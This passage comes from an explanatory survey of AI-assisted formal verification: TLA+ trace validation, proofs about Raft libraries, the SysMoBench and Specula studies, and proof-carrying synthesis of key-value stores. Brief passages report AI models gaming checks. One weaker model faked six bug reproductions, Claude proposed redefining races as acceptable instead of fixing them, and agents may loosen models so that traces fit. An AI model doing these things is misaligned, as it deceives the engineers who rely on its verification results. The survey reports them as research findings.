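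Live logs include combinations of load and failure that no tester thought of. But checking them finds a violation only after it has happened. PObserve could show that A's late write had replaced B's, but by then B's work would be gone. A faster check can limit the damage. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) describes a monitor for µONOS, a system for controlling computer networks. The monitor compares running services with their formal specifications in near real time.

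Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has also begun checking its running systems against formal models. Parthiban, Nalla and Wat-Kim (2024) cautioned in *How we use formal modeling, lightweight simulations, and chaos testing* that formal modelling validates a design, not its implementation, and that engineers have to keep the models up to date. Couvrat (2026), in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production*, presented FETCh, a system that continuously checks production behaviour against TLA+ specifications. It found a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed.

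*Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes how another Datadog project applied related checks to agent-written code for Helix, a system that stores and delivers streams of messages. The team generated TLA+ specifications from written design decisions and used the same invariants in simulation tests, a model checker and monitoring. These checks test whether each state satisfies the invariants, without matching every step to the formal model. They are easier to set up than trace validation, but they don't detect a departure from the design until it breaks an invariant.

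In one case, Helix discarded data from memory before it had safely reached the disk. When the simulator caused a disk error at that moment, the program did not retry the write, and the data was lost. Keles and colleagues say that a code reviewer could easily have missed this. The team began with 500 simulated runs of each component and later ran 10 million across all of them. They accept that incomplete invariants could still produce false confidence, and they rely on data from running systems to find where the invariants are wrong.

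### Two Raft libraries

Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne of Antithesis combined trace validation with proof in a study published in November 2026. They wanted to find out whether the versions of Raft that engineers use keep the original protocol's guarantees. They chose the Raft libraries of etcd and HashiCorp, which differ considerably from each other and from the published protocol.

An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, read the source code and wrote TLA+ models of the two designs, including their data structures and how they handle concurrency. Padhye and Wayne reviewed the safety properties by hand, decided which features to include and which scenarios TLC should check, and refined the AI's output themselves in one place.

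The formal models cover these additions to basic Raft:

| Feature | Purpose | etcd | HashiCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-votes | a node asks whether it could win before it starts an election | yes | yes |
| Snapshots | a copy of the current data replaces old log entries | yes | yes |
| Leadership transfer | a leader hands over to another node | yes | yes |
| Read indexes | a node answers a read with up-to-date data without adding the read to the log | yes | no |
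| Asynchronous storage writes | a node keeps working while the disk saves data | yes | no |
| Membership changes | nodes join or leave the cluster | yes | no |

The etcd developers deliberately departed from the Raft paper's method for membership changes, so the original proof does not cover etcd's method.

Padhye and Wayne then alternated between three checks. They ran the libraries in Antithesis's simulator and compared the traces with the formal models. They also used model checking to look for violations of the safety properties, and tried to prove that no violation was possible. Each check exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. They fixed the bugs, refined the models and repeated the checks until they had complete proofs and every test run matched the models.

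This combination deals with the weakness of trace validation described above. If a formal model is too permissive, the traces match but the proof fails, because the model allows executions that break the property. If the model is too strict, the proof may succeed, but trace validation will fail when a test makes the code do something the model forbids.

A failed proof attempt can also reveal an assumption that nobody has written down. To prove that each term has at most one leader, for example, engineers must show that no step can create a second one. If one node is already the leader for term 8 and another has votes from a majority for the same term, there is still only one leader, but the next step could create another. This situation never arises in Raft because each node votes only once per term, so the proof has to include that fact. If the code sometimes lets a node vote twice in a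 term, and the formal model includes this behaviour, the attempt to prove that fact will fail.

The final proofs establish three main safety properties of Raft: no term has two leaders, every later leader has all the committed entries, and no two nodes apply different commands at the same position in the log. According to Lim, the bugs in Raft libraries violated the last property. The proofs apply to the designs with Padhye and Wayne's fixes and workarounds, not to unpatched versions. Because they cover only safety properties, they would not rule out a liveness bug like the one that left a HashiCorp node rejecting every request.

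Such proofs are still difficult for AI models. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark of proofs about TLA+ specifications, including specifications of etcd's and HashiCorp's Raft libraries. The best AI model proved 31 of the 70 hardest targets. Antithesis notes that earlier formal models of the two libraries, which were designed for trace validation rather than ease of proof, were still unproved on that benchmark as of 20 November 2026. A formal model that is easy to compare with logs may therefore be a poor starting point for a proof. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this result too, but it has published the models and proofs.

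### What remains unproved

The proofs cover every execution of the formal models, but the evidence that the code matches those models still depends on the recorded runs. If no test makes a leader crash while it is sending a snapshot, no trace shows what the code does in that case, and the code may not follow the model.

Engineers can use the formal model to find such omissions. Metadata's *Notes from the TLA+ Community Event* (2025) describes ModelFuzz, a tool that runs a system, replays its trace on the formal model and uses the result to measure test coverage. It then changes the test by reordering events, crashes or message deliveries. ModelFuzz found one new bug in etcd, and 12 new bugs and two known ones in RedisRaft, another Raft implementation. It makes the recorded runs more varied, but they still cover only a small part of what the code can do.

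The other gap comes from details that the formal model or the log leaves out. Suppose a program writes "saved" in its log when it has only handed the data to the operating system. The log will match a formal model in which saved data survives a power failure, although the real data may not. NATS, the messaging system that confirmed messages before they were safely on disk, could have passed such a check.

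Trace validation can catch an error inside a single logged step only if the log records the relevant details. In the HashiCorp race, a leader labelled a command with a term it had not won. Trace validation would reveal this mistake if a test triggered the race and the log included the term, not just the fact that a command was received.

Each change to the code may also break the match. The etcd project had a TLA+ model that engineers had built for trace validation, but by the time of the Antithesis study it no longer reflected the code. If coding agents change the code frequently, a formal model that nobody rechecks could be wrong within days. Teams can reduce this risk by validating new traces whenever they change the program, as they do with ordinary tests.

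## Can AI write the specifications and find the bugs?

Model checking and trace validation need a specification, and few teams have had the time or skill to write one and keep it up to date. If coding agents could derive specifications from code, engineers could check far more software, including code that other agents wrote.

### A race in Azure Storage

In May 2025 Cheng Huang, who had written TLA+ specifications by hand for ten years, reported that AI models had derived a specification from the source code of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and that the specification had exposed a bug. Computer Things' *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025) recounts the claim.

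Huang's team used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can run various AI models, on code from Azure Storage. They gave it only the name of a feature and the directory that contained it. One model planned the work in eight steps. Another found the relevant files, described how the code worked and wrote a TLA+ specification with more than ten invariants. The main safety invariant was exactly the one the team expected.

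The team still had to guide the work. Huang noticed that the specification lacked one of the mechanisms Azure uses to prevent races, and told the AI model to look for it. After TLC reported a violation, the team asked the AI model to go through the code's change history, and it found a second safeguard it had missed. Within hours, this process exposed a real race that code reviews and extensive tests had not found. A server that had just lost its role as leader could delete an item while the new leader was adding a reference to it. Huang wrote that the specification "rivals human work", but an expert had corrected it, and a beginner might not have noticed that anything was missing.

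### Eleven systems and four tests

One success does not tell us how often AI gets a specification right. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, built a benchmark to measure this. An AI model receives the source code of a real system and a list of the operations to include, and must write a formal model of the system in TLA+. The benchmark has eleven systems:

| System | What it does | Lines of code |
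|---|---|---|
| Asterinas spinlock | lock | 213 |
| Asterinas mutex | lock | 186 |
| Asterinas read-write mutex | lock | 395 |
| Asterinas ring buffer | shared data structure | 615 |
| etcd Raft | keeps copies of data identical | 2,159 |
| Redis Raft | keeps copies of data identical | 2,394 |
| Xline CURP | keeps copies of data identical | 4,064 |
| ZooKeeper | elects a leader | 5,360 |
| PGo dqueue | distributed queue | 175 |
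| PGo locksvc | lock server | 281 |
| PGo raftkvs | key-value store based on Raft | 3,163 |

Asterinas is an operating system. PGo is a compiler, and it generated the last three programs from specifications.

Each AI-written specification goes through four tests:

1. Syntax: does the TLA+ parser accept it?
2. Runtime: what share of its actions can TLC carry out without an error?
3. Conformance: what share of the real program's logged actions can the formal model reproduce, according to trace validation?
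4. Invariants: what share of a fixed list of safety and liveness properties holds in the formal model?

People wrote the properties in advance, and a separate AI model translates them into the names that each specification uses. A violation usually means that the formal model is wrong, because few of the formal models match the code closely, but it could in principle reveal a bug in the real system.

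On a benchmark in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks for its specification of a spinlock. On etcd's Raft library, it was the only one of four AI models whose specification, written directly from the code, reached the conformance test, and that specification reproduced only 8% of the library's actions. Across the benchmark, the AI models' specifications violated 42% of the liveness properties but only 8% of the safety properties.

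In May 2026 SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers, published the team's results for eleven newer AI models. Nearly all wrote valid syntax, but on average they scored about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. Invariant scores ranged from 16% to 81%, with Gemini 3.1 scoring highest. The locks were easy for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on Redis Raft and CURP. The conformance figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2025, because the team now checks each logged step separately instead of following a whole trace.

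Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, where AI models wrote TLA+ from descriptions in ordinary language. At best, 26.6% of runs passed the parser and 8.6% passed TLC. Part of the difference may come from the rules, since SysMoBench originally gave each agent five attempts, counted the best one and allowed up to three rounds of corrections.

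### The textbook protocol in place of the code

When the SysMoBench team asked Claude for a specification of etcd's Raft library, it produced one that ran without errors and looked polished. But it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with etcd.

Claude Sonnet made a less obvious mistake of this kind with ZooKeeper, whose servers elect a leader by sending each other votes. Each server keeps one vote per sender, so a new vote replaces the sender's previous one. Claude's formal model instead added every vote to a set, as many textbook specifications do. If server B first votes for itself and then switches to C, the real program keeps only the vote for C, but the formal model keeps both. The formal model can then count both votes and reach a state that the real program never enters.

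The same specification also left out states that occur in every real election. ZooKeeper numbers its rounds of voting. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves to round 2 and then processes the message. Claude combined these two steps into a single condition that prevented a server from processing messages from a later round.

A specification that keeps old votes can cause false alarms, which waste an engineer's time. A specification that leaves out real states is more dangerous, because TLC never searches those states and so cannot find bugs there. A copy of the Raft paper's specification is not much use either, because the bugs in HashiCorp's library came from code that departed from the protocol or added to it.

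AI models also did badly on the PGo programs, whose repetitive code and machine-generated variable names give few clues about their purpose. Coding agents usually choose meaningful names, so their code may be easier for an AI model to understand.

### How Specula derives a specification

Several of the SysMoBench researchers also developed Specula, which began as an entry in a 2025 TLA+ competition. It now runs coding agents such as Claude Code through a fixed process that produces a list of bugs without human help.

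The agents begin by proposing invariants. They read the code, comments, documentation, tests, bug reports and change history, and must cite evidence for each invariant. In *Specula*, about 21% of the invariants come from the protocol and 79% from the particular code. The code-specific invariants matter when an implementation departs from its protocol, as MongoDB does with Raft. Standard Raft commits an entry only once a majority of servers have saved it durably. MongoDB can be set to report an entry as committed when a majority have it in memory, which is faster. A checker using the textbook rule would report this as a bug. Specula found the decision in MongoDB's change history and used the weaker invariant that a server never reports an entry as committed before the entry is in its own log.

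The invariants then determine how much detail the formal model needs. Papaya, for example, is a hash map (a table that stores values under keys) that many threads can use at once. To check that it never loses an entry, Specula modelled the marker and pointer for each slot. It left out the function that assigns keys to slots because no invariant depended on it.

A formal model of a whole system usually has too many states to search. Specula therefore makes smaller versions, each for one scenario that looks risky from the evidence. In one etcd scenario, a leader has lost its position but still answers reads, perhaps with old data. For this search, Specula turned off crashes and treated a whole election as one step, because the details of voting did not matter. In ScyllaDB, a distributed database, Specula found that developers had repeatedly fixed the code that removes a node's vote, and that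 the fixes were inconsistent. A search of that scenario found a new bug that could stall reads.

Before searching for bugs, the agents add logging to the program, run it and check that the formal model allows the resulting traces. They also check the model against the protocol's invariants, since an agent may loosen the model to make the traces fit. The agents had to repair the formal model for all 48 systems in the study and revise invariants for 36.

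When TLC finds a violation, an agent tries to make the real program follow the same steps. It starts with ordinary client requests. If they are not enough, it adds delays between requests, then sets up conditions such as data left behind by a crash, and finally inserts delays into the program's own code. It must not put the program directly into an illegal state. If none of this reproduces the violation, the agent works out whether the formal model was wrong and corrects it if so.

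Of the violations that reached this last stage, 47.5% were real bugs, and the agents rejected 48.8% with evidence from the system. If Specula had skipped this stage and reported every violation that TLC found, about half of its reports would have been false alarms.

### A deadlock in libgomp

Libgomp is a library that comes with the GCC compiler and helps programs divide work among threads. Its developers asked the Specula team to check a proposed change to its barriers. A barrier is a point in a program where each thread waits until all the others have arrived. Specula found that an existing barrier, which the change had not introduced, could deadlock as follows:

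1. All the threads in a group reach the barrier and go to sleep while one task is still unfinished.
2. A thread outside the group completes that task, and the library wakes one of the sleeping threads to handle the remaining work.
3. The code that wakes the thread fails to mark any work as pending.
4. The thread goes back to sleep although work is still waiting, and no thread can finish the barrier.

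Two pieces of code in libgomp can wake a thread, and one of them omitted the mark. The other, which runs in the common case when a program creates a new task, was correct, so nobody had found the deadlock, which had been in the library since 2021. Specula reproduced it by adding a carefully timed delay to the outside thread, which made the rare race cause a deadlock every time.

Specula also found a bug in the proposed barrier. If the program cancelled the work at the wrong moment, some threads stopped while the rest continued. The run took about six hours of computing, and people spent another hour and a half confirming the two bugs. The developer of the proposed change agreed that both were real.

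### What Specula found and what it cost

The researchers ran Specula on 36 distributed and 12 concurrent systems, each with 2,000 to 95,000 lines of code. It found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new and 42 were known but not yet fixed. The team reported 89 to the developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Four projects account for 46 of the 68 confirmed bugs, and one of those projects, Autobahn, is a research prototype.

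TLC exposed 200 of the bugs, and the agents noticed the other 49 while reading and modelling the code. The median counterexample had nine steps, compared with 35 for the DynamoDB bug that TLC found at AWS. One new bug was in HashiCorp's Raft library, where a leader whose disk has stalled keeps sending heartbeats. The other nodes therefore do not replace it, and the cluster can neither commit new commands nor recover.

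On five of the systems, the researchers compared Specula with two plainer uses of Claude Code, one of which had the official TLA+ tools. They also tried Specula with weaker AI models. The middle column gives the overall quality of the formal models on SysMoBench's four tests:

| Set-up | Quality of formal models | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 81% | 2 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and TLA+ tools | 82% | 3 |
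| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 |
| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 10 |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 0 |

Claude Code with TLA+ tools wrote fairly good formal models but found only three bugs. The researchers supplied the invariants used to score the models' quality, but to find bugs, an agent must also work out what should be true and which scenarios to search. Specula's process helps mainly with those two tasks. The plainer agents also made seven false reports in total, all about libspdm, a library for a security protocol. In one, the agent assumed the program had verified a certificate, although the protocol does not guarantee this.

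Specula cost about 5 to 37 times as much as Claude Code alone, depending on the system, so we don't know how many bugs the plainer agents would have found with the same budget. Across all 48 systems, Specula's median cost was $57 and its median time was 3.7 hours, with the most expensive check costing $168. These figures leave out the time people spend reviewing the results, but they are still very small compared with weeks of an engineer's work.

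Using a cheaper AI model raised the cost per bug. Sonnet 4.6 cost 61% as much as Opus 4.8 but found a sixth as many bugs, so each one cost about $59 instead of $16. It also faked six reproductions, which Opus 4.8 never did. According to the setup instructions for *Specula*, lowering an AI model's reasoning effort also noticeably reduces the number of bugs it finds. Because the results depend so much on the AI model, newer ones such as Opus 5.5 may well find bugs that Opus 4.8 missed.

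### Sixteen fixes from a few prompts

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported good results from a much simpler method. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), he used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The model wrote mostly in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and sometimes in TLA+. This produced 16 pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed bugs and race conditions.

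*The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the post had about a million views within days. Some readers concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt, while others replied that nobody knew what the proofs verified.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the formal verification company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real. They think the method works because formalising code forces an AI model to state how the code behaves and what it assumes. The number of fixes does not by itself show how much this helped, because Opus 5.5 might have found some of the bugs just by reading the code, as Specula's agents did with 49 of theirs. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same code and ask for an ordinary review.

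### Wayne's objections and the replies

In June 2025, Huang's report prompted Hillel Wayne, who writes Computer Things and has taught TLA+ for years, to test Claude 3.7. It corrected syntax errors, explained counterexamples of more than 20 steps and handled tedious edits well. But most of the properties it suggested were trivial or uninteresting. When TLC found a race, Claude often proposed changing the specification to say that races were acceptable or never happened. Neither change would fix the real system, which needs a mechanism to prevent the race.

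By March 2026, about 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contained the word "Claude". In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Wayne examined one project with AI-written specifications. One of them could not run and contained two checks that could never fail. The specification let a program import data if the data was signed or a setting allowed unsigned data. One check tested whether the program refused data when neither condition was true, which only repeats the definition.

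Wayne sees this problem in almost every specification that AI writes. AI models tend to choose "obvious" properties, which fail only if the specification contains a slip. In the lease design, an obvious property would be that a client becomes the holder when it takes the lease. The rule that the numbers in the server's log always increase is more valuable, because it fails only after a particular combination of an expiry, a second client and a late write. Even with explicit instructions, Wayne and one of his clients could not get Claude to write a good liveness property.

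The fault may lie with the user rather than the AI. Wayne mentions a specification that Huang later produced with AI, which has a much better property: a read never returns an older version of the data than one already committed. But Huang is an expert, and the system already had a complete specification in P. If people must know formal methods to get good results from AI, AI does less to spread those methods. One of Wayne's readers suggested that AI might make the work harder, since reviewing can take more skill than writing.

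Wayne also warned that the article might be out of date by June. That month Erdem (2026), in *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant*, reported a test on etcd. An etcd client can hold a lease and renew it repeatedly. If the client revokes the lease while a reply to an earlier renewal is waiting in a queue, it can then read that reply and conclude that the lease is still valid. Erdem gave a tool based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 some code and four recorded runs, but no properties to check. The tool wrote an invariant that ruled out such old replies, and TLC found a six-step counterexample. The run cost about 30 cents. Someone had reported the bug after the AI model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the report.

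The recorded runs already contained the error, which weakens this evidence. When Erdem gave Claude the runs with neutral labels and without the tool or TLA+, Claude found the same problem for 19 cents. On a program that Erdem had written to be correct, the tool searched 485,401 states and reported no violation, which is reassuring but is only one case.

Specula is a better answer to Wayne because its AI-written invariants exposed rare-interleaving bugs in dozens of systems. But Claude Code with only the standard TLA+ tools found three bugs where Specula found 62, which fits Wayne's experience of what happens without expert guidance. Specula's researchers built that guidance into its process. Liveness also remains a weakness, since more than 99% of Specula's invariants are safety properties and it looks for stuck programs mainly with TLC's deadlock check.

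In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, written after Cherny's post, Wayne (2026) called it "nonsense" that formal methods would solve the problems of AI-written software once and for all. Some requirements cannot be TLA+ properties of a system, however well an AI model writes the specification. A TLA+ property is true or false of a single execution, so it cannot directly express a rule that 95% of requests get an answer within five milliseconds, which depends on many executions. Many security properties cannot be expressed directly either, because they compare two executions. Engineers can sometimes get round this by changing the specification, for example by modelling two copies of the system side by side.

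### Finding bugs and showing that none remain

If a test makes the real program deadlock, the bug is real, even if the specification that led to it was poor. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the formal model or the invariants may be incomplete. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of an AI model that translates a program into Lean but drops an error path. The proofs would still succeed, and the bug in that path would remain.

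Specula's results with different AI models show that a clean result can be misleading. With Sonnet 4.6, it found no bugs in MongoDB, but the researchers' full list has 15. A team that used only this weaker model might have concluded that MongoDB had no such bugs. Opus 4.8 may have missed others, and the researchers say that Specula does not formally guarantee that its formal models or invariants are complete.

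Even with a perfect formal model, TLC checks only the sizes it searches, so a result for every size needs a proof. AI models have improved at writing such proofs too. *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (2026) reports that the TLA+ proof system could not automatically complete proofs for an abstract version of Raft, and that Claude Opus 4.6 did "an excellent job" with them.

A proof about an abstract protocol does not rule out mistakes in the code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Those proofs cover every execution of the code they model. But as Antithesis points out, they model only single-threaded code, so they do not cover interleavings.

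### Runs on AI-written code

People wrote most of the code in these studies. MongoDB, etcd and libgomp are older than coding agents, and Huang's case involved an established Microsoft service. The results therefore measure how well AI finds mistakes that people made.

Specula could do worse on new AI-written code, because it relies heavily on records of what developers intended. It cited bug reports, proposed changes or security notices for 74% of its invariants, and earlier fixes, change history or tests for 43%. A service that a coding agent has just written has almost none of this history. Its tests and comments may repeat the agent's mistaken assumptions if the agent wrote those too. A written design that a person has approved would be a better source.

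Cherny's run is probably the closest to a test on AI-written code. In December 2025, Cherny said that Claude Code had written every line of 259 pull requests from the previous 30 days (quoted in Willison, 2025). Wolff says in *Engineering at AI Speed* that the Claude Code team uses its own tools to produce 90% of its production code. Neither figure is specific to the Claude Agent SDK, so we can't tell how many of the 16 pull requests corrected AI mistakes.

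Datadog's Helix team used specifications on code known to be written by agents, but the team had recorded its design decisions first, so the agents did not have to guess what the code was for. In a much smaller trial, *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) used TLA+ and Lean alongside ordinary tests to enforce one rule in an inventory program. Eisele wanted a check that would still reject a bad change after the agent's original conversation was gone, and left people to decide what the rule should be.

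## Can AI produce concurrent code together with a proof?

A proof can cover any number of clients and every interleaving, while a model checker's result holds only for the sizes it searched and a test covers only the runs it tried. Until recently, experts needed months or years to write such a proof for a distributed system. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote small distributed databases and proofs of their correctness in hours.

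### An invariant that every step preserves

Consider a lock with one field, called owner. It contains the name of the client that holds the lock, or "none". Each client is either idle or working, and the system can take two kinds of step:

- Take: if owner is "none", an idle client writes its own name there and starts working.
- Release: a working client sets owner back to "none" and becomes idle.

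The safety property is that two clients never work at the same time. It can't be proved just by checking that it is true at the start and that no step can make it false, because the second check fails. The property also holds in some states the lock never reaches, and a step from one of those states can make it false. For example, if A is working while owner is "none", only one client is working, but B can take the lock and start working too.

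The engineer needs a stronger statement: whenever a client is working, owner contains that client's name. Call this Inv. It implies the safety property because owner can contain only one name. The rest of the proof has three parts:

1. At the start, no client is working, so Inv holds.
2. A client can take the lock only if owner is "none". By Inv, nobody is working at that moment. Afterwards only the new client is working, and owner contains its name.
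3. A client that releases the lock was working, so owner contained its name. By Inv, nobody else was working, so afterwards nobody is.

In the notation of the lease example, with ⇒ for "implies", the whole argument is

Init ⇒ Inv

Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′

Inv ⇒ Safe

A condition that satisfies the first two lines is an inductive invariant. Every execution is a series of Take and Release steps, so Inv holds after the first step, then after the second, and so on, whatever the interleaving. The same argument works for any number of clients. With six clients, the repaired lease design had 734,485 states to search, but a proof needs only one argument for each kind of step.

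If the lock can expire, the proof fails at the expiry step, which is where the design is wrong. Expiry sets owner to "none" while A may still be working, which violates Inv. In this case the safety property is false, but a proof can also fail when the property is true and the engineer has not yet found a strong enough invariant. A failed proof does not show which has happened.

The steps in the proof must also match what the processor does. In the proof, Take checks the field and writes to it in one step. If the real code does this in two steps, two clients can both read "none" and start working. Real locks therefore rely on a processor instruction that reads and writes in one step.

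### From a simple specification to a real program

A distributed lock has no single owner field. Suppose the nodes pass the lock to each other in messages. An engineer can still compare this program with a simple specification that has one owner field and one kind of step, in which owner changes from one node's name to another's. To do so, the engineer decides which owner each state of the program corresponds to:

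| Step | What the nodes do | Owner in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A holds the lock | A |
| 1 | A gives up the lock and sends it to B | still A |
| 2 | B receives the message and holds the lock | B |

In a refinement proof, the engineer maps each program state s to a specification state f(s). The engineer then shows that the program's starting state maps to the specification's starting state, and that for every step the program can take from s to t, either f(s) = f(t) or the specification allows a step from f(s) to f(t). Step 1 in the table leaves the specification's state unchanged, and step 2 matches a step the specification allows. Once this is proved, any safety property that the specification guarantees for the owner also holds for the program. Trace validation makes the same comparison, but only for recorded runs.

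Now suppose the network delivers A's message twice. B could take the lock, pass it to C, and then take it again when the second copy arrives. B and C would then both hold the lock, and the proof would fail because no single owner would correspond to that state. The engineer could fix the program by numbering each handover so that nodes ignore old messages.

A proof about a real system has thousands of such cases, and people make mistakes when they check them by hand. They therefore use a proof assistant, a program in which definitions and proofs are written as code and a small core called the kernel checks every step. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean work this way. Dafny and Verus (for Rust programs) instead pass most of the work to an automatic solver, and the programmer supplies invariants and other hints.

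Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are an unusually good task for AI models because the proof checker rejects nonsense and the agent has to try again. A person does not have to read the proof, which matters when it is many times longer than the program. But somebody still has to read the specification, since the checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement.

### What proofs cost before AI

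Three projects showed that people could prove distributed programs correct. IronFleet, from Microsoft Research in 2015, built a replicated service and a key-value store. The project took about 3.7 person-years, including time to develop the method, and produced about 5,000 lines of code and 39,000 lines of proof. Verdi, from the University of Washington, included a version of Raft whose proof was about 50,000 lines long and needed 90 invariants. Chapar, another key-value store, took 9 to 12 months of expert work to prove, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

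Software without concurrency has also needed long proofs. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler, about the same ratio as for IronFleet.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the finished systems IronFleet, Verdi's Raft and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. Chapar's proof, for instance, relied on the network never delivering a message twice, but the code underneath did not guarantee this. Three other bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that check the proofs. None was a mistake in the protocols that the proofs covered.

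These results suggest that proofs are very effective against the faults they cover. They also show that testers of a verified system can concentrate on the places where proved code meets unproved code.

### Growing the code and the proof together

Inductive Deductive Synthesis (IDS) adds to a program and its proof in small steps, and Rocq checks each step. By contrast, a coding agent that writes the whole program before proving it correct must produce a very large proof at once, and finds out only at the end if the design was wrong or too hard to prove.

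Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a counter. A person writes the specification, which has two operations, increment and read, and two laws: reading a new counter gives 0, and reading after an increment gives one more than before. The agent might store the counter as a list and read it by taking the list's length. It can prove the first law immediately and leave a placeholder for the proof of the second. Rocq accepts the unfinished file if everything in it type-checks, and the agent fills in the missing proof later.

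Rocq's acceptance of a placeholder does not show that the missing proof exists. IDS therefore also watches whether the number of placeholders is falling. A run proceeds as follows:

1. An agent splits the task into smaller parts and writes some of the program and proof, with placeholders for the rest.
2. Rocq checks the result, which takes about four seconds for Chapar's specification. If there is an error, the agent repairs the step or returns to an earlier version.
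3. If the design looks promising but the agent is stuck on one proof, a second agent suggests lemmas (smaller statements that help to prove the main one).
4. If the design is a dead end, the second agent reads the record of failed attempts and proposes a new design.
5. IDS runs each completed program on five machines and uses its speed to guide further designs.

The agents may not change the specification or add assumptions. A script also rejects proofs that are complete but empty, a problem that the next section covers.

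The first design for Chapar's specification kept all of a node's data in one large object. To prove anything about it, the agent had to reason about every key and every message together, and it got stuck. IDS then changed the design to give each key its own small table, which split the proof into one easy case per key.

### Seven key-value stores

The researchers tested IDS on Chapar's specification and six new ones, which they developed with an expert. Each describes a store that keeps copies of its data on several nodes, and what a client may see when the copies differ. They compared IDS with two standard coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, under the same limits on time and money. The table shows how many of three attempts succeeded:

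| Guarantee | Meaning | Codex | Claude Code | IDS | IDS time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | a client sees its own earlier writes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 hours, $52 |
| Monotonic writes | a client's writes take effect in order | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 hours, $58 |
| Both of the above | | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 hours, $93 |
| Monotonic reads | a client never sees an older version after a newer one | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 hours, $102 |
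| Causal consistency (Chapar) | whoever sees a write also sees the writes it depended on | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 hours, $148 |
| Causal consistency (new version) | the same, specified differently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 hours, $155 |
| Labelled causal consistency | the same, but only for topics a client follows | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 hours, $136 |

If a specification counts as solved when at least two attempts succeed, IDS solved all seven and the other agents solved two each. IDS averaged about 6.9 hours and $106 per specification. Its one failed attempt ran out of budget and produced nothing, which is much safer than producing a program that looks finished but is wrong.

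IDS mainly used Codex itself, so its advantage comes largely from the process. The researchers also removed one part of the process at a time. Adding up their results for the seven specifications gives these totals:

| Version of IDS | Successful attempts out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 20 |
| No written advice on proof techniques | 19 |
| No new designs after a dead end | 8 |
| No suggested lemmas | 5 |
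| Program fixed before the proof begins | 4 |
| Rocq reports only "accepted" or "rejected" | 1 |

The last row shows how much the agents depend on detailed error messages. Rocq normally reports what remains to prove and which facts are available at that point, so the agent can see why a step failed. Advice on proof techniques mattered much less because the agents rediscovered the techniques themselves, though they took longer.

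The proofs did not make the programs slow. IDS's version of Chapar handled up to three times as many operations per second as one of the two published versions. People had written the published programs to be simple to prove, using data structures that grew with every write. IDS tried more designs and found some whose data structures stayed small. Category Labs also reports, from its work on the Monad blockchain, that verification often leads to simpler code and sometimes to faster or more parallel code.

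Agarwal and colleagues say that IDS was about 200 times faster than the experts who built Chapar. That comparison favors IDS, because Chapar's proof has been public for years, so the AI model may have seen it in training, and because IDS started from a finished specification. The six new specifications are a better test, although the guarantees themselves are standard. An expert took a few days to write those six, so a team with a new kind of system should expect days of human work as well as hours of computing.

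The comparison with standard agents may already be out of date, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 have successors. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the formal models in Antithesis's Raft study, which ended with complete safety proofs.

### A hundred attempts without a proof

To test whether a developer could skip the proof and ask for many versions of the program instead, the researchers had Codex write 100 candidates for each of four guarantees: read your writes, monotonic writes, monotonic reads and causal consistency. They ran the best candidate with several clients in an order of events chosen to expose mistakes, then tried to prove that it refined the specification.

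When Codex had the formal specification, the best candidate passed both checks for one of the four guarantees, read your writes, but none passed when it had only a paragraph of ordinary language. A correct program could in principle fail the second check because nobody found a proof, so the failures are not necessarily all bugs, but a developer who needs the guarantee still can't rely on a program that failed.

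The result also shows that a formal specification is of limited use to an agent that can't check its work against it. Codex had a specification of exactly what the store had to do, but a hundred attempts were still not enough for three of the four guarantees.

Writing the proof is hard even when the program is correct. When the researchers gave Claude Code the programs that IDS had produced and asked only for the proofs, it completed four of the seven. It failed on the three versions of causal consistency, where one write can depend on a chain of earlier writes by different clients.

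### What the specifications leave out

Proofs make up 87 to 97% of the lines that IDS produced. The results for Chapar's specification and for labelled causal consistency are 3,037 and 3,924 lines long, so the programs probably have between about 100 and 500 lines each. They are much smaller than etcd's Raft library, and a production database has many more features.

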